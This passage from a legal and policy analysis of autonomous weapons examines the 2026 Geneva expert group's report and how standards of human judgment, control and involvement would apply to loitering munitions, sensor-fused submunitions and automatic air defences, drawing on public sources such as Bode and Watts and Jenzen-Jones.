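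Delegations read the list differently. Ireland insisted that the measures were not optional, and warned that the text would only restate IHL if they became illustrative. Belgium also wanted them to be mandatory. India thought that a state might apply one or two of them and not the rest, while South Korea and Finland called them examples. France, which generally supported human control, said that not all of them are needed in every case. The United States wanted the group to decide whether it was writing a menu or a list of measures that are always needed. On 3 September the Chair revised the wording again to balance these views.

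Many states accepted the text on the understanding that its list of measures offers examples, so it cannot easily support a claim that every measure is compulsory. IHL may still require a particular measure in a particular attack. If the only way to avoid excessive harm in a town is to watch the weapon and be able to stop it, the commander has to do so even if the list only offers examples.

The draft was firmer in its prohibitions. The December version prohibited the use of LAWS if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances of their use. The ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the prohibitions in the July draft and singled out the corresponding paragraph 32. This rule would forbid sending the robot across a province for a month if nobody could forecast what it would hit. The rule requires that people can foresee and limit the effects, so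 a stop command matters only where they need one to do so.

### Türkiye's statement and the verdicts

Hours before the adoption of the text, Türkiye said it was joining the consensus on the basis that the elements neither create new legal obligations nor expand existing ones, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. It said that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

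Türkiye added that the paragraphs containing "must" reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only as far as that state is already bound. This matters to Türkiye because it has not joined Additional Protocol I. Its examples of such paragraphs included paragraph 32 but not 35 or 36, and paragraph 36 by then contained the measures. The list was not exhaustive, so the omission is only a hint that paragraphs 35 and 36 were weaker.

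Türkiye's statement cannot determine what the report means for other governments, and the report is non-binding. But the statement makes it difficult to cite Türkiye's acceptance of the report as evidence of a new customary rule. The Chair agreed to record the statement, and nobody took the floor to disagree. Australia and Czechia had already expressed a similar view, saying that control and human judgment are means of complying with IHL and not a separate obligation.

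States that wanted more were disappointed but did not reject the result. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the level of ambition was "quite below our expectations", though it also called the common understandings "no minor feat".

Before the adoption, Human Rights Watch praised the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It urged delegations to adopt that draft or a stronger one, and to keep the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Three days after the adoption, it concluded that the final report was a sufficient basis for negotiations but did not fully reflect the progress of the talks.

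Austria had warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Review Conference nevertheless only extended the talks. Ireland's question is therefore likely to come up again when the group drafts an instrument.

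## Loitering munitions

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a close airborne counterpart to the robot in the valley. It is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that flies to an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives into a radar it detects, without anyone approving that particular target. IAI's Harop carries a camera, so an operator can choose the target and call off the dive. Several armies have bought each weapon, and comparing the two shows whether the standards distinguish between real weapons as well as invented ones.

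### From launch to impact

Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, define loitering munitions as expendable uncrewed aircraft that can use sensors to hover over, detect and crash into targets. The warhead sits inside the aircraft, so a successful attack destroys the aircraft as well as the target. A crew sets a search area and launches the munition, often from a canister on a truck. It flies to the area by satellite navigation or along a programmed route, circles while its sensor searches, and dives when it has a target. Designers built the first models to hit air-defence radars that crews could not locate exactly because the enemy kept moving them.

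A loitering munition can circle an area for hours, while an ordinary homing missile has little time to search before it hits something or runs out of fuel. An operator watching through a data link can use the extra time to examine a target and change their mind. Otherwise, the crew's information about the area becomes more out of date the longer the munition flies.

### The Harpy and the Harop

The Harpy has a passive seeker that picks up radar transmissions. Before launch, the crew programs a loitering area and the frequency bands that count as a target. When the seeker picks up a signal in one of those bands, the Harpy homes in on the source without further human approval. If the enemy shuts down the radar during the dive, the Harpy breaks off and goes back to circling, but the crew has no control over this abort function.

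The figures below come from Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), which took the range and endurance from IAI.

| | Harpy | Harop |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Radar-frequency seeker | Daylight and infrared cameras |
| Range | 200 km | 200 km |
| Endurance | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| Weight | 114 kg | 135 kg |
| Who picks the target | The munition, within a set area and set frequencies | An operator, from live video |
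| What stops an attack | The radar shutting down | The operator, who can then attack again |

The names Harpy and Harop are not enough to establish how a particular army uses either weapon. IAI developed a data link for the Harpy in the early 2000s so that operators could designate targets remotely, and some analysts describe the Harop as able to home in on radars by itself. Bode and Watts could not verify which modes armed forces use. IAI's brochure for the newest version, *HARPY NG* (2025), still promotes autonomy as an advantage, calling the weapon "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and advertising it as fire-and-forget. This section compares a Harpy whose crew cannot recall it with a Harop whose operator picks each target.

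The Harpy attacks any radar in certain bands. That is a class of target, so the Harpy fits the Geneva characterization of an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon's directive would require senior approval for it. A Harop falls outside both official definitions when its operator has picked out one launcher for it to attack, because it then has a specific target.

### How much ground a search covers

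A simple formula shows how differently the same munition can expose the people below it:

area swept = speed × width of the strip the sensor covers × hours aloft

A munition that flies at 180 kilometres an hour and searches a strip five kilometres wide, figures chosen only for illustration, sweeps 150 square kilometres in ten minutes (180 × 5 × 1/6). A crew that knows roughly where an enemy battery is could confine the munition to a circle four kilometres in radius, or about 50 square kilometres, which it would cover three times in those ten minutes. In six hours it could sweep 5,400 square kilometres (180 × 5 × 6), which is the area of a small province and 1,350 times the size of the robot's square.

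The risk to civilians also depends on what else in the area matches the target profile. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is one civilian transmitter in the programmed bands for every 1,000 square kilometres. The chance that the circle contains one is then about one in twenty. If it does, and the battery's radar is also on, the munition is equally likely to find either first, so the overall chance of a wrong strike is about 2.5 per cent. The province would contain five or six such transmitters. If it also had 20 enemy radars, the munition would have about a one-in-five chance of finding a civilian transmitter first.

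Those odds get worse if the enemy switches off its radars, a common defence against weapons that home in on them. In the circle, the risk doubles to about 5 per cent, because only a civilian transmitter is left to find. In the province, a munition with six hours to search would almost certainly find one.

A Harpy's crew can reduce the risk of hitting a civilian transmitter by programming only frequencies that no civilian in the area uses. *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, correctly argues that the Harpy remains predictable because it attacks only within an area and frequency range that a person has selected, and it cannot learn or change its rules. Even so, its attacks can have unpredictable results if the crew doesn't know what is transmitting below. The Harpy also can't detect what surrounds a radar. It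 receives the same signal from a mobile radar parked beside a school as from one in a desert, whereas a Harop operator might see the school.

### The two weapons under the three standards

The table shows how the strict and lenient readings apply to the two searches, assuming that the crew has recent information about the battery and that no civilian transmitter near it matches the profile.

| Reading | Harpy, ten minutes over a known battery | Harpy, six hours over a province | Harop with a working link |
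|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judgment | Allowed, but with a recall link if one would work | Allowed only if the commander's assessment will hold for six hours; same rule on links | Allowed |
| Lenient judgment | Allowed | Allowed if the commander honestly expects lawful results | Allowed |
| Strict control | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed if the operator sees enough and has time to decide |
| Lenient control | Allowed | Allowed only if the commander knows enough to expect lawful effects | Allowed |
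| Strict involvement | Allowed if qualified people have judged each stage | Allowed only if their judgment stays sound; may need live supervision | Allowed on the same condition |
| Lenient involvement | Allowed | Allowed if the users expect every attack to be lawful | Allowed |

Strict control, as ICRAC defined it, bars a Harpy without a recall link. Limiting the search to a smaller area or a shorter time does not help, because the crew still cannot stop the attack. Adding a link might not be enough either. ICRAC also requires full awareness of the target area, and the original Harpy has no camera, so even with a link its crew could not see what it was about to hit. To meet the standard, the Harpy would need both a link and a camera, like the Harop.

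This result depends on when the attack begins. If it begins at activation, as Boulanin and colleagues hold, even a strict human control standard only limits where and when the Harpy can operate.

Comparing the Harpy with the AGM-88 gives a good reason to prefer that outcome. CEPA mentions the AGM-88, an air-launched missile used by Ukraine that also automatically finds and homes in on radar transmissions. Its flight is short, and few people think its crews have lost control of it because they can't call it back. Anyone who accepts the AGM-88 but rejects every use of the Harpy therefore needs a reason other than the lack of a recall link. The obvious one is that the Harpy can search for much longer, but that concern supports limiting its searches rather than rejecting every use of it.

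Horowitz and Scharre defend such weapons by arguing that trained operators understand how they behave in particular environments and what their limits are. This argument works well for the ten-minute search but less well for the province-wide one, where the crew may understand the Harpy perfectly and still not know whether an airport has switched on a new radar since morning.

### Three facts that change the answer

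IAI advertises that crews can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". A commander who launches it this way may still know that no civilian transmitter in the region uses the same frequencies as the enemy's radars. That could be enough for distinction, but it isn't enough for proportionality, because a commander who doesn't know where a radar is doesn't know who is near it. This may matter little over open sea or empty desert, but over an inhabited province a strict judgment standard would normally require the crew to locate the radars first or use a weapon with a camera.

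The ability to recall the munition is decisive only under the strict reading of "human control". Under the strict reading of "human judgment", it matters when the crew's information may go out of date and a link would work despite jamming. The ten-minute search leaves little time for the radar or the civilians to move. Over six hours, a convoy of refugees could stop beside the target, and a commander with a usable link would have no good excuse for leaving the link off. The lenient readings don't require a link in either case.

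If the commander knows that a civilian airport's radar matches the programmed bands and lies within the search area, every reading, even the most lenient, forbids launching the Harpy, because nobody could honestly expect a lawful result. The crew would have to narrow the bands or move the search area. A Harop operator could work in the same area by looking at the source before attacking. The Harop can therefore be used in some places where the Harpy cannot, but this difference in permitted uses does not result from the choice between "judgment", "control" and "involvement".

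More human control does not always narrow the range of victims. The Harpy attacks things that emit radar signals, whereas the Harop attacks whatever its operator picks. Watts and Bode report that in 2016 a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry accused Azerbaijan of using a Harop against a bus carrying Armenian military volunteers, killing seven. A person may well have selected the bus. The standards require that a person can decide whether to attack, and the rules on attacks determine whether that decision was lawful.

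### A survey of 24 munitions

Bode and Watts consider the Harpy unusual among loitering munitions. Their study is the most detailed comparison of these weapons in the debate over human control. They selected 24 models acquired by at least 16 states and recorded each one's range, sensors, warhead and targets, whether software could navigate, track or recognise targets, and the operator's role. They relied on public material, preferring documents from manufacturers and defence ministries, supplemented by press reports, earlier catalogues and social media posts. They also examined the use of such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

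All 24 munitions appeared to have some automated navigation, and most manufacturers said that an operator had to approve each strike. Most of the munitions had an abort function. At least eight seemed to have software for recognising targets or objects. Three were designed mainly to attack radars, eight to attack armour, and 13 to attack soldiers and light vehicles. Fourteen could carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people. The paper describes a shift since the early 2010s from large weapons like the Harpy towards portable ones that infantry can use, some of them in towns.

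Bode and Watts conclude that automation has already reduced the quality of human control over particular targeting decisions, and that many of these munitions have a "latent capability" to select and strike targets without further human intervention. The second conclusion is easier to support. Brochures can show that a weapon has recognition software, but not whether soldiers rely on it, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that they could not observe the weapons in use or establish the rules of engagement. Makers also exaggerate. Horowitz, whom Bode and Watts quote, observed that the advertised autonomy often consists of flight corrections on the way to a target a person has identified. And since Bode and Watts chose the 24 munitions partly for their prominence, the proportions may not hold for the whole market.

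Latent capability matters for all three standards because, if a weapon can already recognise targets, the requirement for an operator's approval may be only a software setting or an order, which an army can change without buying anything. IAI lists operator control and full autonomy as options for one munition, which has both a camera and a radar seeker. A legal reviewer who approves such a weapon in its supervised mode has not assessed what it does in its fully autonomous mode.

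Bode and Watts, who published the study with Article 36, want states to preserve real-time human assessment of specific targets. They would also limit the area and duration of searches and keep autonomous munitions out of populated areas. The limits on area and duration would still allow the ten-minute Harpy search, but requiring real-time assessment of each target would bar the Harpy as an autonomous weapon, since its crew never assesses the particular radar. A standard of "human judgment", "human control" or "human involvement" could include either the limits or the requirement.

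### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous loitering munition has attacked people concerns the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that flies for about 30 minutes and has a range of ten kilometres. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described an offensive that Libya's government launched in March 2020 against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It said that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", its label for the Kargu-2, and other loitering munitions had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. According to the panel, the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

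The passage doesn't establish that a machine had hunted people by its own choice for the first time, although many news outlets took it to mean that. The word "or" leaves open whether Kargu-2s or remotely piloted drones carried out any given attack. A munition programmed so that it can attack without a link might still have had its link on at the time. It might also have been flying to coordinates or a vehicle that a person had selected, although the panel's description of a "fire, forget and find" capability suggests more than that. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the US military academy at West Point, notes that the report does not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. The report's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but this appears to refer to Haftar's air-defence systems.

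Experts disagreed about how much to infer from the report. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints an article from The Verge that quotes two of them. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that machine learning selected targets. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, accepted that an army could use the Kargu-2 autonomously but said it was not necessarily known whether one had done so. He added that the fighting also involved missiles and howitzers, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

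Bode and Watts found that in 2018 STM advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". After the UN report appeared, the company said that an operator carries out every strike and that autonomy is only for navigation. An engineer who worked on the weapon told CEPA's author the same in 2023. But STM had a commercial reason to advertise autonomy and a political reason to deny autonomous strikes later, and the engineer's account of the software does not show what the version in Libya could do. The evidence suggests that autonomous attacks were possible, but it does not prove that they happened.

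If the Kargu-2 did choose its own targets, it was a harder case than the Harpy, even though it searched far less ground. At an assumed 60 kilometres an hour, with a camera covering a strip 200 metres wide, it would search six square kilometres in half an hour, about a nine-hundredth of the province. But STM said its software could respond to vehicles and people, which are far more common than radars. Six square kilometres along a coastal road might contain hundreds of civilian cars. Under strict judgment, a commander could order such a search only with good reason to believe that everything on that stretch of road belonged to the enemy. Aiming the weapon at people would raise a further objection.

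### Drones that lose their link

Most attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link that both armies try to jam, often just as the drone descends towards its target. Manufacturers have responded with software that can complete the attack if the signal fails. This software may do either of two different jobs, although reports often call all of these drones autonomous.

More commonly, an operator sees a target on the screen and locks the drone on to it, and the software then follows the target's image. The American Switchblade can track a designated target even if it moves, and the Polish Warmate has a "fully autonomous attack mode" that its maker limits to selected targets, according to Bode and Watts. Ukraine's security service described something similar after its June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, saying that some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help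 of AI, and detonated on reaching designated targets. This account is evidence that drones completed attacks without a link, but not that they chose which aircraft to destroy.

In the other arrangement, which resembles the Harpy's, a drone loses contact before anyone has chosen a target, searches for something that matches a profile, and attacks what it finds. Bode and Watts quote officials at AeroVironment, the Switchblade's maker, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous mission with that weapon "pretty much exists today", which suggests that engineering is no longer the main obstacle. But this doesn't show that soldiers use the technology, and observers can rarely tell from outside whether they do. Kallenborn said that a Kargu-2 operating autonomously looks exactly like one under manual control.

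Suppose an operator locks a drone on to an army truck one kilometre away and immediately loses the link. Flying at 100 kilometres an hour, the drone hits the truck 36 seconds later. The operator chose that truck, had recent information about it and can expect little to change in half a minute. Both readings of "judgment" and of "involvement" allow the attack, as does lenient control. Strict control forbids it if that means someone must be able to abort until the last moment, but such a rule would also forbid most guided missiles. Ireland's argument that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgment is weak when the flight lasts only 36 seconds.

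If the drone had lost its link before the operator found the truck, and the drone had then searched the area for any truck, the operator's judgment would cover only trucks as a class. Trucks are not military by nature, so the drone could easily select a civilian one. The strict readings of "judgment" and "involvement" would confine the drone to places where the commander knew that every truck was military. The ICRC's proposed limit to military objectives by nature would rule out trucks as a target profile everywhere.

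Designers have to anticipate a fault that falls between these cases. A drone follows the operator's chosen truck behind some trees, loses sight of it and locks on to a different truck that comes out on the other side. The software has now selected the target. A drone that must break off when it loses its lock still attacks only a target that a person chose, but if its software may look for a replacement, it becomes an autonomous weapon during its dive.

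## Sensor-fused submunitions

A sensor-fused submunition is a small warhead that falls from a shell, rocket or bomb, scans the ground beneath it with sensors and fires at an object that resembles an armoured vehicle. It selects its own target on every flight but has only a few seconds to do so. Manufacturers have produced such weapons since the 1990s. Several governments that argue in Geneva for human control own them, so the weapons are a useful test of what those governments can mean by "human control".

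### From the gun to the target

BONUS, a 155-millimetre artillery shell from Sweden and France, shows the sequence. The details come from *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, by the arms specialist Jenzen-Jones (2021), and *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions*, a briefing by Gerhardsson (2002) on behalf of the manufacturer.

1. A gun crew fires the shell at a point up to 35 kilometres away. The shell passes its point of no return as it leaves the barrel.
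2. Over the target area the shell releases two submunitions. Each unfolds small wings and falls at 45 metres a second, spinning 15 times a second.
3. From a height of 175 metres, the submunition's tilted sensors sweep a shrinking spiral inside a circle 200 metres across.
4. Software compares the readings with a target profile. Infrared detectors measure heat, and in the later Mk II version a laser also measures shape, so the software rejects anything too tall, too low or too wide.
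5. When an object matches, the warhead detonates at once. The explosion folds a metal dish into a slug that flies at more than two kilometres a second and strikes the vehicle from above, where its armour is thinnest.
6. If nothing matches, the submunition destroys itself when its time runs out or when it hits the ground. A self-deactivating feature should disable it if that fails.

A fall of 175 metres at 45 metres a second takes just under four seconds. The circle covers about 32,000 square metres, roughly 1/125 of the square in which the tank-hunting robot could roam for two hours.

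The German SMArt 155 shell also carries two submunitions, but they descend by parachute and combine infrared sensors with radar. According to Diehl BGT Defence (2008), one of the companies behind it, the warhead fires the first time its sensors pass over an object that matches its target profile.

The American CBU-105 is a guided bomb that holds ten canisters, each containing four disc-shaped warheads called skeets. Each canister descends by parachute until a small rocket spins it and lifts it slightly. It then throws out its skeets, which search separate patches of ground. A skeet that selects a vehicle fires a main slug at it, surrounded by 16 smaller ones that can hit people and unarmoured vehicles nearby. A skeet that finds nothing destroys itself eight seconds after release or about 15 metres above the ground.

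| | BONUS Mk II | SMArt 155 | CBU-105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Artillery shell | Artillery shell | Guided bomb |
| Warheads | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Weight of each warhead unit | 6.5 kg | 6–7 kg | 3.4 kg |
| Sensors | Infrared, laser | Infrared, radar | Infrared, laser |
| Search | 32,000 m² in under 4 seconds | 35,000 m² | Up to 8 seconds |

### Misses, false alarms and duds

A submunition can miss a tank, fire at something that is not a tank, or fail to explode. Gerhardsson gives results for 25 BONUS submunitions that had targets within their search areas. Nineteen detected a target and 16 hit one. Three gave false alarms, which presumably means that they fired at something else, and the other three destroyed themselves on hitting the ground, so none was a dud.

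The trial was small and the figures are the manufacturer's. The version described had no laser to measure shape, so the Mk II may do better. But a rate of three in 25 matters because artillery crews rarely fire these shells singly. Gerhardsson's estimates for sandy desert ranged from six to twelve shells for an even chance of destroying 30 per cent of the targets. Twelve shells release 24 submunitions, and at the trial's rate about three of them would fire at the wrong object, which might be a patch of hot sand in the desert or a tractor on farmland.

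General Dynamics OTS's *155mm SMArt* advertises that the shell meets the Pentagon's requirements on unexploded ordnance. An American air controller who used the CBU-105 in Iraq credited it with "a zero dud rate". Jenzen-Jones replies that evidence from real use clearly contradicts this, but he gives no measured dud rate from combat. He also quotes bomb-disposal specialists who judged unexploded skeets "orders of magnitude safer" than other submunitions.

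### Iraq, Yemen and Ukraine

American forces used these weapons in Iraq in 2003. Near Kirkuk, the same air controller called for 16 CBU-105s, carrying 640 skeets, against vehicles, guns and troops spread along a four-kilometre ridge. He said they destroyed more in five minutes than 16 ordinary bombs could have. American artillery also fired 108 rounds of SADARM, a shell much like BONUS, and destroyed 48 vehicles. Those rounds carried 216 submunitions, an average of one destroyed vehicle for every four or five submunitions. Some of the others may have searched empty ground or hit vehicles without destroying them, so this ratio does not show how many malfunctioned.

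There is less evidence from later wars. Jenzen-Jones reproduces a photograph of a skeet near al-Amar in Yemen in 2015, during the Saudi-led air campaign, and another of a Russian sensor-fused submunition that failed to function in Syria that year. An armed group in Syria published a video on the value of reusing such duds, which suggests that they can be dangerous even where they rarely explode by accident.

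Jenzen-Jones's 2021 listing of BONUS and SMArt 155 as unused in combat is out of date. *BONUS MKII*, a page by the manufacturer KNDS, says that the French army has proved the shell in operations. The encyclopedia article *Bofors 155 Bonus* mentions confirmed use of that shell in Ukraine, and another, *SMArt 155*, says that Ukraine received some of the 9,000 SMArt shells ordered. Neither article shows how often the submunitions hit tanks or anything else.

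### What the standards require of a gun crew

ICRAC's strict version of control rules out all three weapons, because the crew selects only an area and the submunition selects the vehicle within it. After firing, the crew cannot halt the attack or react to a change, and nobody can deliberate about a target that the submunition detects and shoots in the same instant. As with the Harpy, the result changes only if the attack counts as beginning at activation, when the crew fires the gun.

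Few governments can want "human control" to mean a power of recall over every weapon. According to BAE Systems' *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition*, Finland, France, Norway, Sweden and the United States all stock the shell. Sweden helped to develop it and has also argued for human control in Geneva. China said in its 2022 paper that people must be able to suspend an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time, yet Jenzen-Jones notes that China has developed an artillery shell with two sensor-fused submunitions. Unless that shell has an unusual recall mechanism, it fails China's own test. Owning a weapon does not make it right, but these stocks are good evidence that most governments do not use "control" in this strict sense.

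A crew can exercise control over effects, the ICRC's version, because the warhead searches a small circle briefly and then destroys itself. The crew must know what is inside the circle and how well the target profile excludes things that aren't targets. Jenzen-Jones reports that older models still in service have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. A crew using one of these would need a circle with no civilian vehicles in it, whereas a crew with a better sensor might accept a parked car at the edge. A crew needs to know more to use the CBU-105 than to use either shell, because its forty warheads search more ground and scatter fragments. Lenient control allows all three weapons on much the same terms, provided that the crew understands how they behave.

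Both readings of "judgment" also allow sensor-fused submunitions. The strict reading requires recent information, and a stop command where feasible. No person could usefully intervene in a four-second search. But a long-range shell is in the air for more than a minute before the search begins, and an observer might see a bus arrive in that time. An army could try to fit a receiver that kept the submunitions from arming, but it would have to survive the firing of the gun and work despite jamming. Armies accept the same risk with ordinary shells, which also cannot be stopped once fired.

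The Pentagon's directive may not apply to BONUS and SMArt 155. It excludes unguided munitions, and Jenzen-Jones classes both shells as unguided because nothing steers them after firing. The US Army could therefore have a weapon that selects its own targets without ever putting it through the senior review for autonomous weapons.

Under the involvement standard, engineers and testers bear most of the responsibility, because a gun crew cannot correct a faulty target profile. A strict version of the standard would require engineers and testers to tell commanders how often the submunitions mistake other objects for targets, because nobody can judge the likely effects of a barrage without that figure.

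### A column and a road

Suppose a drone operator watches eight enemy tanks halt on a farm track with no other vehicles nearby. A battery fires four shells, and 75 seconds later eight submunitions search the track. That night the battery learns from an intercepted message that more tanks should be somewhere along two kilometres of public road. Nobody can see the road. The battery fires five shells, aimed so that the circular search areas of their ten submunitions cover the whole stretch.

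The attack on the road is a normal use of such a weapon. General Dynamics OTS recommends SMArt 155 against targets with large "target location errors", meaning targets whose position the gunners know only roughly.

Paragraph 25 of the 2026 Geneva report classifies the two attacks differently, as it does the robot's. A shell fired at the column is not a lethal autonomous weapon system, because the drone operator has determined the specific group of targets. The same shell is one when the crew fires it at the road, because they have chosen only a class of object and a place. Germany's delegation had said on 31 August, according to the United Nations transcript, that Brazil's amendment on the time and circumstances of the attack might address concerns that excluding fire-and-forget systems would make the characterization too narrow.

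The submunition is the same in both attacks. Its software contains no record of the eight tanks, and it would also fire at a ninth vehicle that drove up beside them. Only the aim point and the short delay connect the operator's choice with what the warhead hits. If the column were moving at 30 kilometres an hour, it would travel 625 metres while the shells were in the air, about three times the width of a search circle, so the gunners would have to aim ahead of it. If the tanks then turned off the track, the submunitions would search ground that nobody had checked, yet the exclusion would apparently still apply because the attackers had selected the group.

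Some delegations wanted the exclusion to cover only "a group of specific targets". Bangladesh argued that this wording would make clear that a human had determined each target, while the adopted wording, "a specific group of targets", might let a system identify individual targets within a broader category. Suppose two more tanks in the column stood under trees where the drone operator could not see them. The adopted wording probably covers them as part of the formation, but Bangladesh's preferred wording would not, because no human had determined those two targets.

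The difference between the column and the road also affects the duty to verify targets. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides that duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object under the law, and confirming that it is the one about to be struck. People can complete all four steps for the column before the guns fire, but they cannot complete the last step for the road because the submunition finds its object only after launch.

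Sari concludes that a machine may carry out that last step if its users can predict how it will do so. He contrasts this with the ICRC's view, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), that users must be satisfied when they activate the weapon that every possible strike will be lawful. For a search this short, the two views require nearly the same preparation. The crew must know what else uses the road and how reliably the profile rejects it.

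If one civilian vehicle enters the stretch every minute and travels at 50 kilometres an hour, each takes 2.4 minutes to cross, so two or three are usually on it. A four-second search leaves little time for new vehicles to arrive, but it does not protect those already on the road. The strict readings of "judgment" and "involvement" would require someone to look at the road first or close it to civilians. Control over effects would require the same unless the crew had good evidence that the profile rejects ordinary traffic. The lenient reading of "judgment" would require only an honest expectation of lawful results.

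### A ban that depends on number and weight

The CBU-105 is unlawful for many countries, but for reasons that have nothing to do with judgment, control or involvement. In Dublin, the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) agreed a treaty that forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions. These are weapons that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, often over a wide area, and the duds go on killing civilians for years. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition with all of these features:

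- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery whose exhaustion leaves it permanently inoperable.

The Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* explains that a munition lacking any one of the five features counts as a cluster munition. Jenzen-Jones applied this test to five weapons. BONUS and SMArt 155 have all five features. The CBU-105 has the last three but fails on number and weight because it carries forty skeets of 3.4 kilograms each. A single canister with four skeets would still fail on weight. The Russian RBK-500 bomb fails because it holds 15 submunitions, but a Russian rocket with five submunitions of the same type would pass.

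Article 2(2)(c) does not mention who selects the target, or whether anyone supervises the weapon or can recall it. It exempts a munition only if its submunitions can detect and engage a target, so a shell whose submunitions simply fell and exploded would not qualify. Automatic target detection, which is the reason for concern in Geneva, was a safeguard for the negotiators in Dublin because they wanted to prevent indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from duds.

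Some critics consider the limits on number and weight arbitrary. Jenzen-Jones cites the argument that neither limit can be shown to prevent indiscriminate effects or reduce the risk from duds. He adds that the CBU-105, though banned, is the most accurately delivered of the five weapons he examined. It would take twenty BONUS shells to release as many warheads as one CBU-105, and he warns that firing more munitions creates more chances for error.

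These are fair criticisms of the treaty's limits, but the limit on number caps how many mistakes one release can cause. As an illustration, at the BONUS trial's rate of false alarms, a bomb with forty warheads would fire at about five wrong objects, while shells with two warheads would fire at about one wrong object for every four shells used. Inspectors can also count and weigh submunitions without knowing a commander's intentions.

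None of the three standards, on any reading, would ban the bomb but permit the two shells. Strict control bans all three weapons, and the other readings permit all three, with tighter limits on the bomb. The treaty rule that does distinguish them is based on physical features, and governments could add a similar rule to any of the three standards. The existing rule binds only states that join that treaty, and the United States, which developed the CBU-105, has not joined.

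### The record of earlier cluster munitions

The case for accepting these shells depends on commanders choosing a suitable circle. At the Geneva talks in May 2025, Human Rights Watch gave a reason to doubt that they would. Supporters of cluster munitions had often said that armies could use them safely against tanks in a desert, but states that acquired them repeatedly used them in cities and towns. The group's speaker had seen the effects on populated areas in every conflict where she had documented their use. She warned that autonomous weapons, too, would probably spread or be misused once they existed.

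Sensor-fused submunitions lack some of the features that made older cluster munitions so harmful. An ordinary bomblet that lands in a market explodes regardless of what is there, whereas a BONUS submunition over the same market should fire only if something matches its target profile. Price also discourages careless use. A 2002 Pentagon memo put BONUS at $25,000 to $35,000 a round. Commanders also sometimes change weapons near a city. Two American artillery officers recalled that their division doubled its use of ordinary high-explosive shells around Baghdad in 2003 because it was concerned about duds from older cluster rounds.

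Those safeguards are weakest in towns, where a search circle may contain dozens of vehicles and an older sensor may not distinguish a lorry from a troop carrier. Self-destruction can also cause harm. Jenzen-Jones asks whether the warhead still forms its armour-piercing slug when it destroys itself, and what happens if the warhead is pointing away from the target area.

Human Rights Watch's warning therefore counts against any standard that only restricts use, whether it requires human "judgment", "control" or "involvement". A commander willing to fire into a crowded town after a careless "judgment" could also claim "control" over effects he had not properly assessed. A rule against firing these shells into towns would be clearer, but it would still depend on commanders obeying it in wartime. A ban on possession, like the one in the cluster munitions treaty, would deny commanders the weapon,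 but only in states that accept the ban.

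## Automatic air defence

Warships and military bases have guns and missiles that can detect and fire at an incoming missile without waiting for anyone's approval. Like a sensor-fused submunition, such a weapon may have only seconds to select its target, but it usually has a crew nearby who can switch it off. By 2015 at least 30 countries had these supervised defences, according to Horowitz and Scharre, who add that decades of use had raised few serious questions about their legality. Almost everyone accepts them, so the reasons for accepting them are good evidence of what governments want from human judgment, control and involvement. But air defences have shot down friendly aircraft and airliners while people were at the controls, which casts doubt on some of those reasons.

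### From radar contact to launch

Three American systems show the range of automatic air defences. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, is the last line of defence for a ship or base. Aegis is a warship's combat system. It links the ship's radar, computers and missiles, and can reportedly track more than a hundred targets at once. Patriot is a mobile missile battery that defends an area on land against aircraft and ballistic missiles.

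Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, describe a sequence that such systems share:

1. A radar detects an object and measures its course and speed.
2. A computer compares these with the zones in which the system may fire. Many systems also send an identification signal, which friendly aircraft answer with a code.
3. If there are several threats, the computer ranks them.
4. A launcher or gun fires at the target.

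Patriot's software also classifies each radar contact as an aircraft or a particular kind of missile, based on its flight path, point of origin and other features. The operators see the contact only as a symbol on a screen.

The crew's role depends on the mode:

| Mode | What the crew does | What happens if the crew does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Assesses the target and orders the launch | No shot |
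| Semi-automatic | Authorises a shot that the computer has prepared | No shot |
| Automatic | Sets limits beforehand, watches and can halt the attack | The system fires |

All three systems can run in automatic mode. Even then, a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is a US Army psychologist who has worked with the system since the late 1970s.

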